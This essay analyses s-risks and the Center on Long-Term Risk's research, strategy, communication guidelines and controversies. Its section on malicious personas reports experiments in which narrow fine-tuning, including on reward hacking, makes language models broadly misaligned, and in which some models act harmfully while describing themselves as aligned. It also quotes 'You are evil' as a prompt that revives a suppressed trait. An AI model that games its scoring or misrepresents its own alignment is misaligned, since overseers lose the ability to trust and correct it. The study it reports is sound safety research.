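Focusing on the worst outcomes makes most sense if a few of them account for most of the expected suffering. *Is most expected suffering due to worst case scenarios* (2021) gives precise versions of that claim, one of which is that the worst 1% of outcomes account for more than half. This would be true if those outcomes were, on average, 100 times as bad as the rest. Nobody has measured such a distribution. Even if the claim is right, the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* warns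 against narrowing the focus too quickly to a handful of scenarios, because a broader effort might prevent more suffering overall.

In *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding suspects that the average German in 1900 would have thought atrocities like those of the 1940s very improbable. The example is some evidence against complacency, since it shows that a society can deteriorate quickly and with little warning. But Vinding chose it because of how it turned out, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

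### Interventions that could backfire

The Center on Long-Term Risk's beginner's guide describes many possible interventions and their dangers. Aligning AI with its designers' intentions could stop an uncontrolled system from running vast numbers of suffering simulations, but it could also give a sadistic ruler a dependable tool. A near miss might be worse than a complete failure, because a system that closely tracks human welfare needs only one error to start reducing it. OpenAI had a small accident of this sort in 2019, when a bug made a language model optimise for outputs that people rated poorly. The guide concludes that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly good for reducing s-risks.

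Campaigns to widen moral concern have a similar problem. People who come to value animals or digital minds may treat them better, but they may also want to create far more of them, some with miserable lives. The guide describes research on cooperation between AI systems, and work on security and coordination at AI companies, as more promising. Such targeted work changes fewer things, so it is less likely to have unintended effects. But it depends on a particular account of how disaster would happen, which may omit something crucial. Broader work, such as making political institutions more stable, depends less on any one account, but its effects are harder to trace.

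Writing with the researcher Tobias Baumann, Vinding adds that human civilisation could prevent enormous suffering as well as cause it, for instance by stopping cruelty in alien civilisations. A strategy that looks good judged only on the suffering humans cause may therefore do harm overall. They favour better values and more cooperation, which should help humans both avoid causing suffering and prevent it elsewhere.

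Their argument is about civilisation as a whole, but any charity that tries to steer it faces a similar problem. Suppose an intervention has a 55% chance of preventing some amount of suffering and a 45% chance of causing just as much. Its expected benefit is only a tenth of that amount, and if the odds were slightly worse, it would be harmful in expectation.

CLR's researchers have tried to work out how to act under this kind of uncertainty. CLR says that in 2025 they developed tools for judging whether an intervention, including CLR's own work on personas and bargaining, would reduce s-risks or make things worse. For 2026 they planned to identify the conditions under which others could safely put that work into practice, and the real-world developments that would show it was time to do so. CLR evidently doesn't assume that its main programmes are safe to apply. *Bracketing Cluelessness*,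 which Clifton co-wrote, poses a harder challenge with its case for near-term help.

### Malicious personas in language models

CLR's best evidence of progress comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, in which a language model is fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow set of examples and starts to behave badly in unrelated areas. CLR collaborated on the original 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers to a broad range of questions.

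*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the same effect from bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with 6,000 questions in each. Every set of wrong answers produced more misalignment than the insecure code did. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. In follow-up work, CLR found the effect after training on examples of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. In another CLR case study, the training examples showed no misaligned behaviour.

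A common explanation is that models learn about villains from their original training text, and that fine-tuning strengthens those patterns. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) tests this in four models with publicly available weights. Fine-tuning on misaligned data strengthened internal features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening individual features directly made a well-behaved model give misaligned responses up to 62% of the time. Adjusting the features in misaligned models returned the models' behavior almost to normal.

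The researchers searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Training on those human-written documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on artificial questions and answers with the same content did, so training on stories about villains isn't enough to explain the effect.

It's also doubtful that these models acquire one stable evil character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a model on six kinds of harmful data. Some versions behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, but others gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) likewise cites evidence that the effect varies with the training topic, the model and the answer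 format.

CLR also led work on a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning, researchers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and then remove it when they use the model. The instruction accounts for the bad examples, so training is less likely to make the model malicious in general. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) found that models trained this way on insecure code very rarely showed the trait by default, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought it back. Even "You write secure code" brought out some of the bad behaviour. The method makes the trait depend on certain prompts more than it removes it, which is a serious limitation if a malicious user can choose the prompt. Still, Anthropic found that it prevented both reward hacking and the misalignment that can follow from it.

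These experiments make one step in the s-risk argument more believable, because they show that developers can produce a malicious-seeming model by accident. They also show that a small charity can find a problem that large AI companies take seriously and help develop a partial remedy. But for a model that gives cruel answers to become an s-risk, its malice would have to survive further training and safety checks, and guide its actions over long periods. The system would also need enormous power and a reason to create suffering in particular, when most kinds of harm don't require it. The experiments don't estimate how likely these later steps are. The companies' interest also weakens the case that more money for CLR would make an unusual difference.

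### Bargaining research and its shortage of staff

CLR has fewer results from its work on safe Pareto improvements, changes to bargaining that would leave every party better off. In February 2026 it held a workshop on how AI companies could make such arrangements more likely. Since publishing its agenda in April, it has tested whether language models will make commitments that unwisely rule out these arrangements, and has started building a benchmark of how well models reason about them. But CLR admits that progress is "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". Of its eight summer research fellows in 2026, six worked on personas and only one on safe Pareto improvements. CLR planned a four-week online course that August, partly to find potential hires.

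A shortage of researchers may mean that good opportunities remain open, or that few people find the work promising. It isn't evidence that a larger team would succeed. DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to find most of these arrangements without help, so extra staff would matter mainly in the remaining cases. CLR has also studied how promoting safe Pareto improvements might undermine them, so a larger team would need to know when not to promote them.

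## Information hazards and conflict with other longtermists

Most s-risks depend on people or their machines spreading through space, and preventing human extinction keeps that possible. A project that helps prevent extinction, which most longtermists would count as a success, can therefore look like a mixed result or even a loss to someone who gives suffering priority. CLR belongs to the same movement as people who have built careers on such projects, and it has sought their money and expertise, so what its researchers say about extinction has practical consequences.

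### When is survival worth supporting?

In the 2017 online discussion where Christiano guessed at the probability of s-risks, Althaus turned the 2016 essay's comparison of *R* with *k* into a rule that people should support general work against extinction only if they expect more happiness per unit of suffering than they require. Suppose two people both expect the future to contain 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering. If one requires 10 units and the other requires 1,000, only the first should want that future to happen. They would disagree at any expected ratio between 10 and 1,000, and agree if it were higher or lower.

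Althaus called this analysis simplistic because it leaves out cooperation, moral uncertainty, and how neglected or tractable each kind of work is. The rule also covers only *general* work against extinction, and the cause of extinction matters a great deal. In an essay on priorities for people mainly concerned with preventing bad outcomes, Gloor separated AI from pandemics and nuclear war. A pandemic that killed everyone would prevent humans from settling space, whereas a misaligned AI that killed everyone might settle space itself and create suffering minds. Preventing this could avert both extinction and an s-risk, so Gloor thought AI alignment was probably good by suffering-focused standards, despite the danger of near misses.

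Gloor was more doubtful about work on pandemics and nuclear war. Gloor thought survivors would probably rebuild, and put the chance that a huge catastrophe would only delay space settlement at about 80–93%. In those cases, preventing the catastrophe changes which civilisation reaches space. Gloor thought a rebuilt civilisation would more likely than not be worse than ours, which is a reason for prevention. In the other 7–20% of cases, prevention allows a settlement of space that would otherwise never happen. Gloor tentatively judged that the second effect was larger, and concluded that such work was unpromising and possibly harmful from a suffering-focused perspective.

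For someone who counts only suffering, the two effects cancel out if a rebuilt civilisation would cause about 8% more suffering than ours (assuming a 93% chance of recovery) or 25% more (assuming 80%). Nobody can forecast the suffering of a hypothetical civilisation that precisely. Gloor did not conclude that anyone should let humanity die out, because most people want humanity to continue and Gloor thought morality includes respecting other people's goals as well as caring for those who suffer.

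DiGiovanni reached a similar position in a critique of Brauner and Grosse-Holz, who had argued that reducing extinction risk does good in expectation. They expected our descendants to want roughly what present people would want on reflection, and to have the technology to get it. They added that human survival could have benefits even by suffering-focused standards, because our descendants might keep worse civilisations from settling space and relieve suffering they found there.

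DiGiovanni's moral objection is that adding up happiness and suffering on one scale leads to what philosophers call the Very Repugnant Conclusion. On this additive view, a world of blissful people with no suffering could be worse than a world where a larger population endures nothing but agony, provided the second world also contains enough other lives that are barely worth living. Giving suffering a greater finite weight does not avoid this conclusion. If suffering counts 100 times as much, then 100 times as many barely good lives will outweigh it. The example therefore supports a threshold view much more than it supports CLR's milder claim that happiness cannot "easily" outweigh suffering.

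DiGiovanni also doubts that good values will be enough. A forecaster in 1921 who expected moral progress to keep human-caused suffering from growing would have failed to foresee factory farming, and artificial minds may attract even less sympathy than animals do. However, DiGiovanni counts help for wild animals among the strongest reasons for a suffering-focused person to want humanity to survive. DiGiovanni concludes that the value of preventing extinction is uncertain, and that people with different ethics could agree more easily on improving the future's quality. DiGiovanni opposes attempts to raise extinction risk, partly because a failed attempt could cause other global catastrophes.

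### Could humanity decide later?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and philosophy, suggested in the 2017 discussion that it was too early to answer such questions. Dai wanted to keep civilisation going until people, or a well-designed AI system, understood ethics and decision theory much better. If they then found that survival increased suffering, they could change course. Dai asked why it would be too late by then if it wasn't too late already.

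Christiano agreed that even modest moral uncertainty could easily justify waiting, but doubted that the argument worked for someone committed to a purely suffering-focused view. He thought almost all s-risks arise because some civilisations hate suffering, which makes them vulnerable to threats of it. Preserving such a civilisation might therefore also preserve a target for extortion. Dai found it just as plausible that such civilisations reduce suffering overall, and would have waited to find out.

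Dai's proposal also works only if whoever is in control when philosophers find the answer is willing to act on it. A tyrant or an AI system that was already causing astronomical suffering would have little reason to stop just because philosophers had found an answer. Waiting is therefore a much better plan if people also work to keep such agents from gaining control, which is close to what CLR tries to do.

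### Two kinds of hazard

People who write about s-risks worry about two information hazards. One is that a reader who becomes convinced the future will be terrible may turn to violence. A false forecast could have this effect as easily as a true one, although Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) limits the term to true information.

The other concern is that a detailed account of a worst case could help someone bring it about. An analysis of how AI systems could make credible threats might be useful to an extortionist, and a study of what makes a language model sadistic might show someone how to produce one. Such research can be dangerous even if it isn't pessimistic, so avoiding gloomy language would not make it safer. Withholding technical details would do little about the separate risk that a gloomy essay inspires violence.

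Some people argue for more openness about threats, saying that a superintelligent AI could invent them unaided and that most humans would not give in to threats of astronomical suffering. The first argument is persuasive for superintelligent systems, but it doesn't cover a malicious person using a weaker model, who might well benefit from a published method.

The fear of violence has some basis in recent events. In May 2025 a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. The FBI called the attack terrorism. News organisations reported on a recording, apparently his, in which the speaker called himself a pro-mortalist and objected to people being brought into existence without their consent. There is no documented link between the attacker and CLR or s-risk research. The case shows that a person with an extremely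 negative view of life may act on it violently, but not that philosophical writing made the attacker violent or that more careful writing would have stopped him.

### The 2019 guidelines

FRI and its parent charity, the Effective Altruism Foundation, had tried to deal with the first hazard six years earlier. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes*, identified three beliefs that they thought were dangerous in combination:

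- **Negative future:** on its current path, civilisation will probably produce more bad than good.
- **Naive consequentialist unilateralism:** people should always maximise expected value as they themselves see it, even against common sense and the values of almost everyone else.
- **Taking ideas seriously:** people should take their explicit beliefs and goals literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

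Vollmer and colleagues wanted to break up the combination of unilateralism, taking ideas seriously, and pessimism about the future. They already discouraged unilateralism and considered taking ideas seriously central to effective altruism, so they asked writers to promote pessimism less. This was workable, but it meant asking writers to give less support to a forecast that might be correct.

They recommended writing about practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". They advised anyone who did discuss that question to go beyond academic norms in presenting opposing arguments and to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. They also advised writers to imagine how their "least sophisticated reader" might react before publishing. Researchers could share riskier material privately.

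Vollmer and colleagues did not ask anyone to lie, and they told writers to choose honesty over cooperation if the two conflicted. But a pessimist can write only about practical measures without saying anything false, and readers may never learn that the writer expects the future to be bad.

The guidelines also declared anyone who committed or advocated serious violence unwelcome in the community, though Vollmer and colleagues knew of no specific cases. They thought violence would probably backfire, and feared that mistrust would shut suffering-focused researchers out of work on AI alignment. They openly hoped that careful communication would bring benefits such as large donors, talented staff and advice from senior researchers.

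Nick Beckstead, then a programme officer at the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote a matching document for other longtermists, *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019). He asked them to acknowledge that a future without extinction might still contain great suffering, and to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as the high value of creating many flourishing generations. They could also discuss ways to prevent astronomical harms if an audience seemed receptive. Beckstead likewise ranked truth above cooperation, and told writers not to cite work they thought undeserving. Those who endorsed the document included Open Philanthropy, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bostrom, Ord and Shulman.

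When the foundation described the arrangement in *Effective Altruism Foundation Plans for 2020*, one commenter called it lopsided because suffering-focused writers were to cite the best arguments against their own ethics, while other longtermists were to mention bad futures, which they already had reason to care about under their own ethics. A representative of the foundation replied that both documents included calls for moral uncertainty and honesty, and that balanced writing would win over more people. The commenter was largely right about the difference, since Beckstead asked longtermists to flag contested assumptions and read some suffering-focused essays, but not to present the best case for suffering-focused ethics.

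The commenter also asked whether the foundation would discourage people from arguing peacefully that extinction risk should have lower priority. The representative said such arguments seemed fine. That answer is hard to reconcile with the written advice, because a main reason to give extinction risk lower priority is that the future could be bad overall.

### Knutsson's charge and the million-dollar grant

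Knutsson (2019), a former FRI researcher who was then a doctoral student in Stockholm, accused people in effective altruism of suppressing ideas and censoring research. Knutsson's main example was a grant the foundation received at about the time it was circulating the guidelines. The evidence consists of documents, Knutsson's account of private conversations, and inferences about motives.

Good Ventures lists a $1,000,000 grant to the foundation in July 2019. Open Philanthropy, which recommended the grant, named Beckstead as one of two grant investigators. Open Philanthropy described itself as "ambivalent" about the foundation's earlier work and believed that speculative, suffering-focused ideas could be counterproductive if not communicated carefully. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage more emphasis on goals that different value systems share. In its plans for 2020, the foundation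 wrote that it expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and mentioned this grant. The foundation therefore connected the guidelines with funding, but neither organisation said in its public account that the grant was conditional on them.

Knutsson also quotes messages from Stefan Torges, one of the foundation's directors. Torges sent Knutsson both sets of guidelines on 18 July 2019, called them a "coordinated effort", and accepted that the foundation would promote pessimism and s-risks less. Torges noted that, in return, the foundation had been able to comment on important material from 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book. On 26 July Torges asked whether Knutsson had considered changing the title or abstract of the paper on the world destruction argument, which a journal had recently accepted. Knutsson refused, and Torges did not press the matter.

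The claim that funding depended on following the guidelines rests mainly on testimony. After talking with a manager at the foundation, Knutsson gathered that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. Knutsson also recalls hearing, in essence, that following them would make future funding likely. These recollections deserve weight because Knutsson took part in the conversations, but they give only one side.

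Knutsson then infers that fear of violence was not the whole motive, and that Beckstead may have used the grant to weaken a rival moral view. One of his reasons is that classical utilitarianism can also require killing, yet its supporters promote it freely. This is a fair complaint about consistency, but Beckstead could have sincerely feared violence and also disliked the rival view, and the documents don't show how much either consideration mattered.

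Knutsson asked both organisations about conditions. In the published correspondence with Open Philanthropy, Knutsson reports that a communications officer twice replied that Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to the grant page. According to Knutsson's summary, Torges first answered that he could not share further information, and then that the foundation did not want to engage with Knutsson on the issue. These refusals are not admissions, and they leave the central question open. The foundation later published both sets of guidelines and conceded that it should have sought feedback more systematically and released them sooner.

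The documents do not establish that research was suppressed. The one documented request to alter a scholarly paper failed. Still, the foundation wanted its guidelines to cover "scholarly publications", and it sent them to a university researcher who did not work for it. If anyone decided not to write a paper because of the guidelines, there would be no record of it. A charity has good reason to set communication rules for its own staff, but much less reason to extend them to academics whose job is to follow arguments to their conclusions.

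### What a compromise requires

Long before the grant, Tomasik had argued that people who want to reduce suffering should cooperate with people with other aims, because groups with different values can often get more from a deal than from a struggle for control. Vollmer and colleagues recommended two of his essays on this, *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) and *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014).

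For example, suppose two groups each have an even chance of shaping the future, and the loser gets nothing. Each can expect half of what it wants. If one group mainly wants a flourishing civilisation and the other mainly wants to prevent torture, a flourishing civilisation with strong protections against torture might give each 80% of what it wants. Both should prefer that deal. It is less attractive to an absolute negative utilitarian, who sees no value in the flourishing and must accept whatever suffering remains.

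In 2017, Christiano proposed a similar arrangement in which everyone would spend some time on s-risks and suffering-focused people would do less that makes the world's destruction more likely. Vinding also argues for cooperation in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* and in his work with Baumann.

These arguments support a ban on violence and sabotage, and they give suffering-focused people a reason to help with goals they don't fully share. They give less support to keeping quiet about whether the future will be good. People need to know what the other side believes to strike a fair bargain, and a philosopher can promise not to attack anyone without leaving out a conclusion. So one can accept Tomasik's case for compromise and still agree with much of Knutsson's complaint.

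### Unpublished research and a departure

Secrecy is still an issue at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), though it now mainly affects strategic research. In its review of 2025, CLR wrote that much of its work on when and how to intervene "remains non-public". Outsiders can check its published experiments on malicious personas, but not all of its reasons for thinking that someone could use the results safely. CLR may also miss errors that a critic would have caught. Donors, whom it asked for $400,000 towards its 2026 budget, have to rely more on CLR's own judgment of its work.

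The review gives no reason for withholding the strategic research, so it may not all be hazardous. Some of CLR's other work was not ready to publish, including a study of whether training AI systems on zero-sum games makes them spiteful. CLR has released a memo on what makes an intervention robust, and its *2025 Plans* allocated most of its research effort to experiments that outsiders could readily understand. CLR could also ask reviewers who don't share its ethics to read the private work and publish an overall judgement, which would provide some independent scrutiny without revealing dangerous details.

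Differences over ethics have also affected CLR's staffing. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) announced that she would leave at the end of August, after six months as interim research director, to join the research organisation Forethought. She had concluded that she could do more good by working on other longtermist priorities. In a footnote, she attributed this "in large part" to ethical differences with CLR, saying that she does not hold a suffering-focused view. She planned to stay in touch with s-risk researchers and look for ways to contribute.

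Taylor's decision fits Gloor's view that s-risks are the top priority only for people with strongly suffering-focused ethics. It is one person's choice, but it suggests a hiring problem for a small charity like CLR. If CLR hires people who don't share its ethics, some will probably decide that other work matters more. Hiring only people who do would leave it with fewer candidates and fewer colleagues likely to challenge its priorities.
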